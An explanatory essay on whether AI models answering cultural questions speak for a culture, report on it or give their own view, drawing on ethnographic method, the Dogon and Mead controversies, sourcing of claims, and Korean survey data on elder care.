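# Should an AI model speak for a culture, report on it, or give its own view?

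## Three ways a model can answer a question about a culture

People ask AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, culturally loaded questions. These are questions whose accepted answer differs between cultures, or which ask directly what people in a culture believe. One example is "Is it wrong to put an ageing parent in a care home?", asked about South Korea. A model can report what South Koreans think, speak for them, or give its own view. The wording of the question doesn't show which of these the user wants.

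A model might report, "Many older Koreans see moving a parent into a care home as a failure of duty to one's parents, while others accept it when the parent needs nursing that the family cannot give." The model attributes these beliefs to Koreans and takes no side. The quality of the answer depends on what Koreans believe, which surveys can partly establish. If few older Koreans see the move as a failure of duty, the answer is false, however tactful it sounds and whatever anyone ought to think about care homes.

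A model speaking for Koreans might say, "We owe our parents the care they once gave us, and we do not hand that to strangers." This answer fails if Koreans would not recognise it or would not accept it as theirs. A woman in Busan who has just moved her mother into a home might read it and object that nobody asked her. She could object even if most of her neighbours agreed with it, because her complaint is partly about who is speaking for her.

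The model might give its own view: "It isn't wrong in itself. A parent with advanced dementia may be safer in a good home than with one exhausted daughter, so long as the parent had a say and the family keeps visiting." Surveys of Korean opinion can't refute this view, but problems with its reasons can. The argument is weaker if the homes available to the family are understaffed, or if the parent would experience the move as abandonment, so facts about Korea matter as premises.

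A model could say "It is wrong" when speaking for a culture, reporting on it, or giving its own view, and a reader who can't tell which role the model has taken doesn't know what to check. Being right in one role also doesn't make the model right in another. A true report that most Koreans disapprove of care homes would not show that using one is wrong, and a sound argument that using one is permissible would not show what Koreans believe.

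### Informants and respondents

Ethnographers, who study a people by living among them and talking with them, have long had to distinguish between a similar pair of questions. Robert Levy, a psychiatrist turned anthropologist, interviewed Tahitians in the early 1960s. Decades later, he and his former student Douglas Hollan wrote a handbook chapter on the method, using the example of supercision, a rite of passage in which Tahitians cut a boy's foreskin. An interviewer can ask a Tahitian man to describe exactly how and why Tahitians do this, which treats him as an informant, a person who describes his culture to a researcher. The interviewer can also ask him about his own supercision, whether it changed his life, and what he felt then and feels now. These questions treat him as a respondent, a person who tells a researcher about his own life and opinions. Levy and Hollan moved between the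 two kinds of question within a single interview.

Levy drew the contrast again with a village chief, in a passage that Peaceful Societies (2006), a university website on peaceful peoples, quotes in its review of an article by Hollan. Asking a chief about his responsibilities yields mostly cultural information, while asking "What is it like for you to be a chief?" yields personal experience. Another villager can correct the chief's account of his duties, but not, in the same way, his account of what the job is like for him. Levy knew that people might still be hiding things from him, so he paid attention to faces, evasions, hesitations and slips of the tongue as well as words. The approach is still in use. *Person-Centered Ethnography* (Lowe, 2025) describes its aim as an account of experience from the point of view of the person who acts and feels.

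Ethnographers prefer the word "informant" to "respondent", according to *From Doxastic to Epistemic*, a typology of interview styles, because an informant, besides supplying facts, acts as a teacher who helps the researcher find questions that make sense in the culture. A Korean informant asked the care-home question might well ask in return which parent it is, whether there is an eldest son and whether his wife works, and whether the problem is dementia or a broken hip. A model that reports on Korea can do some of this too, if it has learned which details matter.

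A model is still not an informant in the full sense, since it has no culture of its own to describe. Its reports are second-hand, closer to those of someone who has read many accounts by informants and foreigners. It cannot be a respondent at all. If a model writes "I couldn't sleep the week we moved my father", the sentence has the form of a respondent's answer, but the model has no father, and a hesitation in the text would not reveal feelings about one, as it might have in one of Levy's interviews.

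Speaking for a culture can mean two things. A model can speak on a group's behalf, writing "we" like a delegate stating a position, or it can speak as an imagined member, writing "I" like an actor playing a Korean daughter. A delegate needs the group to accept both the position and the speaker, which raises the question of what gives anyone the standing to represent others. The imagined daughter needs no such acceptance, but Koreans should be able to recognise her as someone who could exist among them. She may be recognisable but quite untypical, such as a daughter who feels nothing but relief, which is fine in a novel but a problem when a reader assumes she is typical.

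### Insider and outsider accounts

The other distinction from ethnography concerns the terms used in a description, and it comes from the linguist Kenneth Pike. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces how Pike arrived at it from the study of speech sounds. Phonetics is the study of all the sounds that human languages use, recorded in one notation, while phonemics is the study of the differences in sound that matter to the speakers of one language. English speakers hear "rip" and "lip" as different words, so the difference between r and l matters in English. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r in "great" quite differently, but that difference doesn't change the word.

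In 1954 Pike took the endings of "phonetic" and "phonemic" and applied them to human behaviour in general. An etic description uses categories that the researcher chose beforehand in order to compare many cultures. An emic description covers one culture at a time and uses the distinctions that its members treat as significant, whether or not they could state them. One of Pike's examples was a pair of identical statements in a parliament, one meant to advance a bill and the other to block it by using up the debating time. They are the same act in an etic description but different acts in an emic one. Pike thought a scholar needed both views, just as a stereoscope needs two pictures to give an image depth, though he believed the emic view went deeper into any particular culture.

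For the care-home question, an outsider (etic) account might define residential care for people over 65 and compare its use in Korea and Germany. An insider (emic) account would start from distinctions Koreans draw, such as the one between a *yoyangwon*, a care home, and a *yoyang byeongwon*, a hospital that takes long-stay elderly patients. An English speaker might call either place a care home. An emic researcher would have to find out whether families feel the difference as a moral one, so that a hospital bed counts as treatment and a care-home bed as giving up.

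The anthropologist Marvin Harris adopted Pike's terms but gave more weight to the outside observer's account. In his best-known case, farmers in southern India told him they fed male and female calves alike, but male calves were significantly more likely to die. The farmers said this was because males were weaker. Hindu belief there forbade killing cattle, and Harris argued that the farmers were culling males they had no use for by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. Even if his economic explanation is wrong, the gap between the farmers' statements and the deaths matters to anyone who reports on a culture. Koreans could sincerely believe that children should nurse their parents at home while the care homes fill up, so a report has to make clear whether it describes what people believe or what they do.

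Pike doubted that the outsider's categories were neutral. He regarded them as the emic terms of another community, that of scientists. Harris replied that if Pike were right, there could be no science of social life. Anthropologists largely stopped debating the question after the 1980s without resolving it.

According to Mostowlansky and Rota, "emic" and "etic" refer to how someone constructs a description, not to whether that person is an insider or an outsider. A Korean sociologist can write an etic account of Korea, and a foreigner who has learned the local distinctions can write an emic one.

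A model can speak for a culture without being asked to. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models about 376,000 questions from Reddit, many of them about Korea, without telling the models to adopt a cultural identity. They measured insider positioning, which is wording that places the writer inside the group described, such as "we" or a hint of shared experience. Some answers still took an insider's stance, most often those from Ministral. One of the three models, Llama, labeled all the answers, including its own. Its labels are imperfect, because of two people who checked a sample, one agreed with every "insider" label but the other agreed with only three in four.

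Pawar and colleagues trace their concept to emic and etic, but they measure stance and deliberately leave the accuracy of the answer aside. An answer can take an insider's stance while using an outsider's concepts, or the reverse. "We Koreans are a collectivist people" uses an insider's pronoun with a term from comparative psychology. "Some families speak of it as a lapse in *hyo*, a child's duty to a parent" has no "we" but uses a Korean distinction. A reader who wants to know how Koreans see the matter learns more from the second sentence.

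### Where a model's words come from

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The writing about Korean care homes might include a daughter's blog post, a newspaper column from Seoul, an American textbook chapter on Confucian values and a film review. All of these shape the same set of predictions, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to keep what Koreans wrote separate from what others wrote about them.

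Later training turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions fairly consistently. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user who asks for the model's own view gets the Assistant's view. Anthropic, where the three work, is confident that this is an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure that the account is complete, because later training might also give a model goals of its own. It is also less sure that the account will hold for future models whose later training is longer.

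A persona prompt instructs a model to answer as a person of a given identity, such as "You are a 45-year-old woman from Daegu." In a short note for the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, Isaac Kauvar treats such an instruction as overriding the default Assistant. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) studies a similar method, cultural prompting, which uses a standing instruction to specify the culture the model should answer from. Cultural prompting is much cheaper than pretraining a separate model for each country.

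Some of these prompts borrow from ethnography. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) reproduces one that explains emic and etic perspectives to the model. The prompt then tells the model that others will read its choice and "your goal is to convince them" that it came from the persona. This is a strange goal if the aim is to learn about the persona, because an answer can convince outside readers by matching what they already believe about Koreans. Harris had a similar worry about human fieldwork. He thought that ethnographers teach their informants how to teach them.

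Weaker cues than a persona prompt also change the answer. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that the language of a question affects which cultural information models draw on. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, each ending in "What should I do?", and separately varied the language and whether the user named a country, as in "I am from India." When the user named a country in both languages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly more group-minded advice in the user's own language than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly more individualist advice. Each shift was about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant shift. These effects are small, but the users had asked for advice, not for a national viewpoint. Someone who writes "I am from Korea, what should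 I do about my mother?" may get an answer that mixes the model's own view with its idea of a Korean view, without indicating which is which.

A model has not grown up in any culture, so if it writes "when I was growing up in Daegu," it is describing something that never happened. The anthropologist Daniel Everett, whose work Mostowlansky and Rota discuss, holds that people take in a culture through experience and acquire background know-how and assumptions that they mostly cannot put into words. A model has text by people who went through this, which gives it a lot to draw on and may be enough for an accurate report. Foreign ethnographers also describe places where they did not grow up, though they have at least been there.

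### What counts as a culture

Everett locates culture in the minds of individuals, whose backgrounds overlap because they have had similar, though never identical, experiences. Culture in this sense covers beliefs, practices and distinctions that a group largely shares. The group may be a nation, religion, region or generation, and one person can belong to several.

Studies of models mostly use countries as a proxy for cultures. Pawar and colleagues say in a footnote that they use country-level Reddit forums this way, though a forum for asking Koreans questions will also attract people who are not Korean. The persona prompt in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* lists kinship, class, age and personal experience among the things that shape an answer, but its only input is the persona's nationality. Jeripity Venkata compares advice with each country's average answers to the World Values Survey,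 a large international opinion survey. On his scale from collectivist to individualist, South Korea scores 3.33 and Germany 3.38. These similar scores are not enough to conclude that Koreans and Germans feel alike about care homes, because the etic scale is built from questions on topics such as divorce, religion and obedience. An average also cannot show whether people within a country agree.

Grouping people by country is still hard to avoid, because survey organisations sample by country and users ask by country. How much this hides depends on the question. Here it may hide a lot, since a man with eighty-year-old parents and a twenty-year-old student are in very different situations, as may be people in a farming village and in a Seoul apartment block. The label "Korean" also includes a Vietnamese-born wife in rural Jeolla who nurses her husband's mother, and it may or may not include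 a daughter in Los Angeles who calls her own mother every night.

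## Reporting on a culture: whose accounts to rely on

A model's reports on a culture are second-hand, so their quality depends on whose accounts it relies on. For the care-home question, a simple rule would be to trust Koreans about Korea, though social scientists have argued about that rule for decades.

### Do members know their own group best?

In *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), the sociologist Robert Merton called the strict form of this rule the doctrine of the Insider. It holds that members have privileged access to certain knowledge about their group, which outsiders cannot get because of their place in society. Merton thought groups tend to make this claim when a society is polarised. His main case was the call in his own day for a "black social science", but he saw the same reasoning in doctrines based on sex, age, religion or nationality. An opposite doctrine credits outsiders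 with seeing a group more clearly because they are detached.

Merton found both doctrines inadequate because each sorts people by a single trait, while everyone holds many positions at once. He called these positions a person's status set. A woman in Busan may be a Korean, a Catholic, the wife of an eldest son and the manager of a care home. Being Korean makes her an insider, but managing the home gives her an interest in the question that most Koreans don't have. A Chinese care worker who has bathed the residents for ten years is an outsider by nationality, yet she knows things about them that their children don't. The insider doctrine is also unstable, because if only Koreans can understand Koreans, then by the same reasoning only Korean women can understand Korean women, and so on down to groups of one.

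Merton expected knowledge of a society to grow through exchange between insiders and outsiders. He agreed with Max Weber that one need not be Caesar to understand Caesar. But he added, in a passage reproduced in Rogers State University's *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, that theorists are tempted to act as though they need not even study Caesar. Someone does this when they infer what Koreans must think about care homes from a textbook chapter on Confucius.

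Anthropologists used to credit good fieldworkers with a special gift for feeling as the natives feel, an image that Bronislaw Malinowski did more than anyone to create. Then his widow published his private diary, in which he was rude about the people he lived among and often wished he were elsewhere. Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, asked how anthropologists come to know what people think and feel, if not through extraordinary empathy.

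The anthropologist Clifford Geertz begins his answer by distinguishing two kinds of concept, a distinction he took from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. An experience-near concept, such as "love", is one that a person would naturally use to say what they or their neighbours feel. An experience-distant concept, such as the psychoanalytic term "object cathexis", is one that specialists use for their own purposes. The difference is one of degree. An ethnographer needs both kinds, because relying only on the first means getting lost in local detail, and relying only on the second means getting lost in jargon.

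This resembles the distinction between emic and etic, but Geertz added that people use experience-near concepts without noticing that they are concepts. "What else could you call a hippopotamus?" he wrote. So a member of a culture may use an idea perfectly and still be unable to explain it.

Geertz studied the words, images, institutions and behaviour through which people presented themselves to one another, rather than trying to imagine himself as a rice farmer. One of the words in Bali was *lek*, which translators usually rendered as "shame". He considered it alongside the Balinese system of titles and birth-order names, which treats a person as someone filling a lasting role, and concluded that *lek* was closer to stage fright, the fear that a public performance will fail and the private individual will show through. A report that shame governs Balinese life would have misled its readers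 even though it was based on a real Balinese word.

Geertz's account is encouraging for a model, up to a point. A model can't share anyone's experience, but Geertz doesn't think understanding comes from shared experience, and a model has been trained on a great many Korean words. However, Geertz had also watched people use the words he studied. He describes a young Javanese man whose wife had suddenly died, and who greeted everyone with a set smile and apologised for her absence. The man told him that one had to be "smooth inside and out". Someone who had only read the greetings might conclude that he was not grieving.

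In *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* (1993), Kirin Narayan doubted that there is a single native point of view. She grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and a German-American mother, and other anthropologists classed her as a "native" anthropologist when she studied India. In villages in the Himalayan foothills of Kangra, people presented her sometimes as a local, sometimes as a city woman from Bombay and, at weddings, as a guest who had come all the way from America.

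A sceptic could attribute this to her mixed parentage, so Narayan also looked at M. N. Srinivas, who was Indian by birth and upbringing. The British anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown had recommended Srinivas's work, saying that as an Indian he understood Indian ways of thought. But to the villagers of Rampura, in southern India, Srinivas was an educated Brahman from the city. The headman scolded him for shaving after his ritual bath rather than before, and the villagers hid unpleasant incidents over sex and money from him.

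Narayan acknowledged that insiders have advantages. She often shared an unspoken understanding with the people she studied, and as a child she knew not to touch the Brahman cook while he served the food. She couldn't have explained this then in terms of "purity and pollution", which makes it an insider's example of Geertz's point. She concluded that even an insider knows a society "from particular locations within it". She quoted the anthropologist Jacques Maquet, who wrote in 1964 that a partial view is not false for being partial, but becomes a problem when somebody takes it for the whole.

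A source's nationality therefore matters less than what they were in a position to know. A daughter can describe what it was like to sign the admission papers. A care worker knows how the residents spend their afternoons, and a statistician knows how many residents there are. Only the mother knows what it is like to live there, and she is probably the least likely to have written about it.

### Griaule and the Dogon

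The French ethnographer Marcel Griaule studied the Dogon of Mali from 1931 until his death in 1956. An essay in Politika says he chose them because he believed their traditions were free of outside religions and European rule. In 1948 he published *Dieu d'eau*, an account of his conversations with a blind elder named Ogotemmêli. In Ogotemmêli's story, the god Amma flung out a lump of clay that became the earth, and twin water spirits called Nommo later created weaving and grain. Griaule presented the story as the pattern for everything the Dogon did, from laying out a field to beating a drum. He wanted to show Europeans that an African people had a philosophy equal to the Greeks', and the book was a great success.

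A second book, *Le renard pâle*, finished by his colleague Germaine Dieterlen, appeared in 1965. It drew mainly on the accounts of two other men, Ambara and Yébéné, and gave a different creation story. It also credited the Dogon with knowing that Sirius has a companion star invisible to the naked eye. Dieterlen explained the differences between the books by saying that each story belonged to a different level of initiation into secret knowledge.

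From 1979 the Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek lived for over a year in Tireli, a village near Griaule's base at Sanga, and returned eight times over the next ten years. In *Dogon Restudied* (1991), he reported that he could find neither creation story. Dogon informants said they had never heard the parts he described to them. One elder asked of the people who had told Griaule such things, "were they by any chance present at the creation"? Van Beek did find Nommo, but as a dreaded spirit that drowns people and had no part in creating the world. Nobody he asked, including the men who had worked with Griaule, knew that Sirius was a double star.

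Van Beek's best answer to the objection that Dogon culture had changed in the meantime is that other old descriptions still fitted. An ethnographer's 1937 account of how a village installs its ritual leader needed no revision more than forty years later, even in a different village. Griaule's own early work on masks also held up. A general loss of tradition would probably not have removed everything in the two later books and left the rest intact.

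Secrecy is harder to rule out, since Griaule said that only a small minority knew these things. Van Beek replied that knowledge shared by very few people is by definition marginal to a culture, and should still leave some trace in public ritual. The secrets he did find were about shameful matters, such as old family quarrels and witchcraft.

Van Beek did not accuse anyone of fraud. In his reconstruction, Griaule had the power of a white man in a colony, worked through interpreters with a few paid informants, and pressed them for ever deeper answers. The Dogon thought it rude to contradict a superior. When Griaule showed his informants insects, expecting a separate name for every species, they obliged by naming two dozen kinds of dung beetle, including one found only in the dung of grey horses. When van Beek himself asked for simple colour terms, his informants likewise named every one of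 the 400 or so colours on his chart, partly because they enjoyed it.

He also looked for the origins of the stories. Ambara had been visiting a Protestant mission since his youth, and in the 1965 book a Nommo dies tied to a tree with his arms outstretched and then returns to life. As for Sirius, an interpreter named Amadingué told van Beek that Ambara had only ever spoken of neighbouring stars of different "generations", like a father and a son. Van Beek thinks the double star came from Griaule, who had studied astronomy in Paris.

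Van Beek admitted that some of this was speculation, and several scholars who commented on his article were unconvinced. Rogier Bedaux, of the national ethnology museum in Leiden, objected that failing to find something after fifty years does not show that it was never there. The British anthropologist Mary Douglas read *Dieu d'eau* as the private reasoning of one brilliant man, not as a picture of Dogon religion. But she wanted to know whom van Beek had consulted, because specialists in medicine or sorcery may know things their neighbours don't. Both asked van Beek for the sourcing details that Griaule had failed to give.

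The best support for van Beek's findings came from Jacky Bouju, who had worked among the Dogon for ten years. He had asked an old priest and several hunters about the 1965 myths, which meant nothing to them. He counted nineteen differences between van Beek's findings and Griaule's, and confirmed all but two. The dispute continued, and van Beek (1992) soon answered another critic in *Myth as science fiction, a reply to De Heusch*. But Bouju's evidence counts for more than another reading of Griaule's books, because he had asked different people and got much the same answers.

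Denise Paulme, who also worked with Ambara, had already warned in 1940 that he described customs fairly accurately but that other villagers hardly ever confirmed his explanations of them. So he was a good source on what the Dogon did but a poor one on what it meant to them. Ogotemmêli's account is still worth reading as the thought of one remarkable person, but it is an error to present it as what the Dogon believe.

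### Mead, Freeman and Shankman

According to Rozenberg Quarterly, the American anthropologist Margaret Mead went to American Samoa in 1925 to test the theory that adolescence is inevitably stressful. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she rejected the theory and described a relaxed adolescence with a good deal of sexual freedom. Derek Freeman, an anthropologist who first went to Samoa in 1940, attacked her account in a 1983 book.

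In 1987 Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, one of two Samoan women who had travelled with Mead in 1926, gave an interview about that time. Freeman concluded from it that the two had jokingly told Mead false stories about the sexual behaviour of Samoan girls, and that she had believed them. According to an extract in Skeptic from a book by the anthropologist Paul Shankman, Freeman privately called the interview the most significant moment of his life. He based his second book, *The Fateful Hoaxing of Margaret Mead* (1999), on the interview.

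Freeman relied on three interviews with Fa'apua'a, a Samoan woman who had been there. If members should be trusted about their own group, this evidence is hard to beat. *The "Fateful Hoaxing" of Margaret Mead* (Shankman, 2013) examined the interview transcripts. An earlier University of Colorado Boulder article, *sex lies and videotape* (2009), reports that some of the evidence in Mead's favour was in Freeman's own unpublished papers.

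Shankman found that Freeman had used the passages that supported his case and ignored those that contradicted it. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Margaret Mead's good name, redeemed* reports that the first interview was especially damaging to Freeman, and that Fa'apua'a was Mead's friend, not her informant. The Atlantic (2013) quotes Shankman as writing that Fa'apua'a "had become a medium for Freeman's own views about Mead".

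Freeman faulted Mead for relying on the tales of two companions, but his own case relied on one of them recalling events from six decades earlier. Shankman's reply refutes Freeman's account of the hoax. It doesn't establish that Mead described Samoa correctly, which depends on how Samoan girls lived in the 1920s. A model asked "Was Mead wrong about Samoa?" should distinguish whether the two women misled her with jokes from whether her description was accurate.

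### The missing speaker

Anthropologists long wrote in a style that made such checks difficult. George Marcus and Dick Cushman called it ethnographic realism in *Ethnographies as Texts* (1982). The anthropologist stays out of the text, writes as if all-knowing, and describes a typical member of the group instead of the individuals they met, so "I saw two men do this" becomes "the Dogon do this". A sentence in this style may well be true, but a reader can't tell whether it is based on a census, a year of observation or one afternoon with one man.

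Claude Meillassoux, a French anthropologist who also worked in Mali, complained that the publications of Griaule's group mix short translated quotations with paraphrase and commentary, so readers can hardly tell the informants' words from the anthropologists'. He stopped using the material even where it supported his own theories. Narayan wanted ethnographers to write about their dealings with particular people, partly because they then can't hide a superficial understanding behind sweeping statements.

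Language models often write like the realist ethnographers, in sentences such as "In Korean culture, caring for one's parents is a sacred duty." An ethnographer who wrote that at least knew who had said it. A model's training data may not have included the speaker's name, because many texts had dropped it before they were used for training. For example, Ambara talks about stars, Griaule writes about a double star, a popular author retells Griaule's account, and a website shortens the retelling to "the Dogon knew about Sirius B". A model that learned the claim from the website could not trace it back to Ambara.

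### A procedure for sourcing a report

The Dogon and Samoan cases suggest how to check any claim about what a people believes. The first step is to identify who said it, when, where and to whom. The date matters because customs and memories change. The listener matters because people adjust what they say to suit whoever is asking, so a courteous answer to a powerful visitor is weak evidence of a belief.

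The model should then separate members' own explanations from those of observers. In the Sirius story, if Amadingué was right, the "generations" of stars were Ambara's explanation and the double star was Griaule's. Either may be worth reporting, but only Ambara's words are evidence of what a Dogon thought.

Finally, a model should keep rival accounts separate. One scholar tried to reconcile *Dieu d'eau* with the rest of Griaule's Dogon work and, in van Beek's judgement, failed. A blend of the two creation stories would describe a religion that nobody, including Ogotemmêli, had ever held. Models are prone to such blending because pretraining mixes all the versions together.

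| What to establish | "The Dogon know that Sirius has a companion star" | "Samoan women hoaxed Margaret Mead" |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | Griaule and Dieterlen, mainly from talks with Ambara and Yébéné | Freeman, from three interviews with Fa'apua'a |
| When | Around 1950 | From 1987 onwards, about events in 1926 |
| To whom | French researchers in a French colony | An inquiry by an established critic of Mead |
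| Member's own words | Stars of different "generations", as Amadingué remembered it | The full interview transcripts |
| Observer's explanation | A double star | A joke that Mead took seriously |
| Rival account | Van Beek found no Dogon who knew of a double star | Shankman found that Freeman had used the interviews selectively |

An AI model can replace the sentence "The Dogon know that Sirius has an invisible companion star" with an account that readers can check: "Marcel Griaule and Germaine Dieterlen reported around 1950, based on conversations with a few men at Sanga in Mali, that the Dogon knew of a companion to Sirius. Walter van Beek, who worked in the same area from 1979, found no Dogon who knew of one and suspects the idea came from Griaule." If the user wants a short answer, the model can say "A French ethnographer reported this, but later researchers couldn't confirm it," which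 keeps the most important part.

The same treatment works for "Koreans see putting a parent in a care home as abandonment." The model should first find out who used the word "abandonment". Suppose it finds a 2023 interview in a local newspaper with a woman in Daegu who said her neighbours had used it. The model can then write, "In a 2023 interview, a woman in Daegu who had moved her father into a care home said that her neighbours called it abandonment." This claim covers the woman's neighbours rather than all Koreans. It is also more informative, because it attributes the word to the neighbours, and the woman may not agree with them. One interview can't establish how many Koreans would side with the neighbours.

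Often the model will find no such interview. It can still say, "This is a common description of older Koreans, but I can't trace it to particular people." It should not invent a source, such as a grandmother in Daegu. A false source is worse than a vague one because readers can at least see the vagueness.

### Whether search with citations is enough

Many assistants now search the web before they answer and link their claims to pages. This helps because users can open the page and often see who wrote it and when. But the page may not support the claim. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked answers about the news from four popular assistants and found serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, in 31 percent of them. Newer assistants may do better. Even a page that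 supports the claim may not be its source, because a model can write its answer from memory and then attach a page that agrees with it.

Better linking would not solve the problem in the Mead case. A search can turn up a page on Tomeki, a book site, where the description of Freeman's 1999 book includes the phrases "sworn testimony" and "compelling evidence". It can also turn up an article describing Mead's good name as redeemed, published by the University of Colorado, Shankman's own employer. An assistant could cite either page accurately and still give the user only one side of the dispute. A prestigious outlet isn't necessarily reliable either. The Atlantic complained in February 2013 that a New York Times Magazine article had alluded to Freeman's claims as if they still stood, more than three years after Shankman's book came out.

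Repetition can also make an unreliable account seem reliable. In *The Sirius Mystery* (1976), Robert Temple accepted Griaule's Dogon material as fact, and writers who believed that extraterrestrials had visited the earth then built on Temple's book. In *Haunting Griaule* (2004), van Beek describes meeting a French tourist at a hotel in Sanga in December 2003. She asked him about a cave mural of Sirius and the planets that she had seen in a book. He told her that there was no such mural, and she left, probably believing that he was ignorant.

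An assistant that retrieved ten pages on Dogon astronomy might treat them as ten independent sources, although all ten could be based on the work of the anthropologist Marcel Griaule. To avoid this, it would have to trace each page back to the person who spoke with the Dogon, and count those people instead of the pages. Some assistants can already follow references this way, but popular books and websites often don't give any.

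Search also can't retrieve what nobody has written down. Ogotemmêli's neighbours published nothing about their religion, and van Beek learned what they thought by going to Tireli and asking. On the care-home question, a search will mostly find accounts from the adult children, who write the blog posts and give the interviews. If the search finds nothing from the residents, the model should tell the user that it is reporting what the children say and doesn't know what their parents think.

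## Reporting on a culture: how far its members agree

A model can trace the word "abandonment" to one woman's neighbours in Daegu without establishing how many other Koreans would use it. Users who ask what Koreans think usually also want to know how many Koreans share a view, and a sentence such as "Koreans believe that children should care for their parents" leaves that out.

### What "Koreans believe" can mean

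The sentence could be about all Koreans, in which case one Korean who disagrees would make it false. It could be about most Koreans, which a survey can check. It could also mean that the belief is typical of Koreans, in the way that laying eggs is typical of ducks even though only females do it. A belief can be typical in this sense because it is more common in Korea than elsewhere, even if most Koreans no longer hold it. Or the sentence could describe an official position. South Korea's Civil Act requires parents and children to support one another, and it would still do so if most Koreans thought the law was out of date.

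Linguists call this kind of sentence a generic, because it makes a claim about a category without saying how many members the claim covers. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications*, told adults about invented animals. People often accepted a sentence such as "lorches have purple feathers" when only some of the animals had them. But people who heard only the sentence assumed that nearly all lorches did. Similarly, a model could write "Koreans believe" when the evidence shows that 40 percent of Koreans hold the belief, and a reader could take it to mean 95 percent.

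In *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, Beukeboom (2025) treats generalisation as a central way everyday language passes on stereotypes, and distinguishes generalising across individuals, situations and time. For example, "Last winter Mrs Kim refused to move her father into a home while he could still recognise her" reports one decision. Without the date and the condition, it becomes "Mrs Kim won't put her father in a home", which describes a lasting attitude. With "Koreans" in place of her name, it becomes "Koreans won't put their parents in homes", and a reader can no longer tell that the claim came from one woman's decision. In *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language*, Beukeboom and Burgers (2019) describe this as a cycle in which biased labels and descriptions keep a stereotype going.

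Language models often write in generics too, including when they summarise scientific texts (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025, *Generics in science communication*). The same paper found that laypeople, scientists and models interpret generics differently. Some generics don't mislead, since nobody who reads "Koreans printed with movable metal type before Gutenberg" thinks every Korean was a printer. Generics about beliefs are riskier, because a reader could reasonably take them to mean that nearly everyone in the group holds the belief.

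In *Writing Against Culture* (1991), Lila Abu-Lughod argued that anthropologists should generalise much less. She had lived with Awlad 'Ali Bedouin families in Egypt and wrote as a "halfie", her term for someone whose national or cultural identity is mixed through migration, foreign schooling or parentage. She argued that generalising from conversations with several people hides the differences between them and makes the group look more uniform, coherent and timeless than it is. The group also looks more foreign, because readers know that their own neighbours quarrel and change their minds, but the people in the book never seem to.

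Her remedy was to write "ethnographies of the particular". An anthropologist would describe how one man and his three wives lived with the arrangement, rather than write that a people "are polygynous". For the care-home question, this would mean following one family through the months before the move, including the brother who objected and then didn't visit.

A story like this can show a reader that Koreans disagree, but not how many are on each side, which a user planning elderly care for a city needs to know. Surveys provide those numbers. If the figures come with a date and a breakdown, they also meet part of Abu-Lughod's objection, but not all of it, because the survey office chose the questions and the possible answers.

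### Who Koreans say should support ageing parents

Statistics Korea (now the Ministry of Data and Statistics) has long asked in its Social Survey who should be responsible for supporting elderly parents. The share of respondents who said the family fell from 89.9 percent in 1998 to 40.7 percent in 2008 and 26.7 percent in 2018. The statement "Most Koreans think that supporting parents is the family's job" was therefore accurate in 1998 but false by 2008. A model's training text includes books and articles from the 1990s that make this claim.

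The ministry has since analysed the answers of people aged 40 to 64, many of whom have ageing parents. Kim Hyun-dong (2026) gives the figures for 2014 and 2024 in an iNews24 report on how this group's views changed.

| Year | Respondents | Said the family should be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | General population | 89.9% |
| 2008 | General population | 40.7% |
| 2018 | General population | 26.7% |
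| 2014 | Ages 40 to 64 | 29.8% |
| 2024 | Ages 40 to 64 | 16.7% |

The comparison with 1998 is rough, because any change in the list of possible answers can move people from one to another. But a separate survey with different wording points the same way. The Korea Welfare Panel asks whether people agree that supporting parents is the children's responsibility. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Parents Should Be Cared for by Children" Is an Old Saying*, 21.4 percent agreed in 2022, down from more than half 15 years earlier. In the panel's 20th round the figure was 20.63 percent, as the same newspaper reported in *Who Should Care for Aging Parents?*

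Most of the people who stopped choosing "the family" still thought it should share the responsibility, so the new generic "Koreans no longer think families should support their parents" is false too. Among those aged 40 to 64 in 2024, 65.0 percent said that family, government and society should share the responsibility, up from 49.0 percent in 2014. Another 16.7 percent named the family alone, so about four in five still gave the family a part. A further 13.4 percent thought parents should provide for themselves.

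The older people in this group changed the most. In 2014, support for shared responsibility fell with age, to 41.4 percent among those aged 60 to 64. By 2024 it was 63.7 percent in that age band and above 60 percent at every age in the group. It had therefore become much less accurate to divide people between 40 and 64 into older Koreans who hold to the traditional view and younger ones who don't, a distinction often used to make a report sound careful. The figures don't cover Koreans in their eighties.

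Support for sharing the responsibility also differs by region, and it is not always higher in cities. Asia Business Daily's *7 out of 10 Middle-aged Adults* covers the south-west and the island of Jeju, where support in 2024 ranged from 59.3 percent in the city of Gwangju to 70.4 percent in North Jeolla, a largely rural province nearby. Since 2020 it had risen by 7.7 points in North Jeolla and fallen by 10.5 points in Gwangju. Regional samples are smaller than national ones, so some of this could be noise.

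A majority view may also not be shared by the people a user has in mind. In the ministry's 2026 survey, published on 18 November 2026, 55.0 percent of respondents said that people should marry, but only 43.9 percent of unmarried men and 29.9 percent of unmarried women agreed, according to Kim Deok-jun's report for the Busan Ilbo (2026). "Most Koreans think people should marry" is therefore true of Koreans overall but not of unmarried Koreans. The overall share was also the highest since 2014, according to Jun (2026) in *More Koreans say people should marry*, so a model can't assume that each traditional belief has weakened further since its training data ended.

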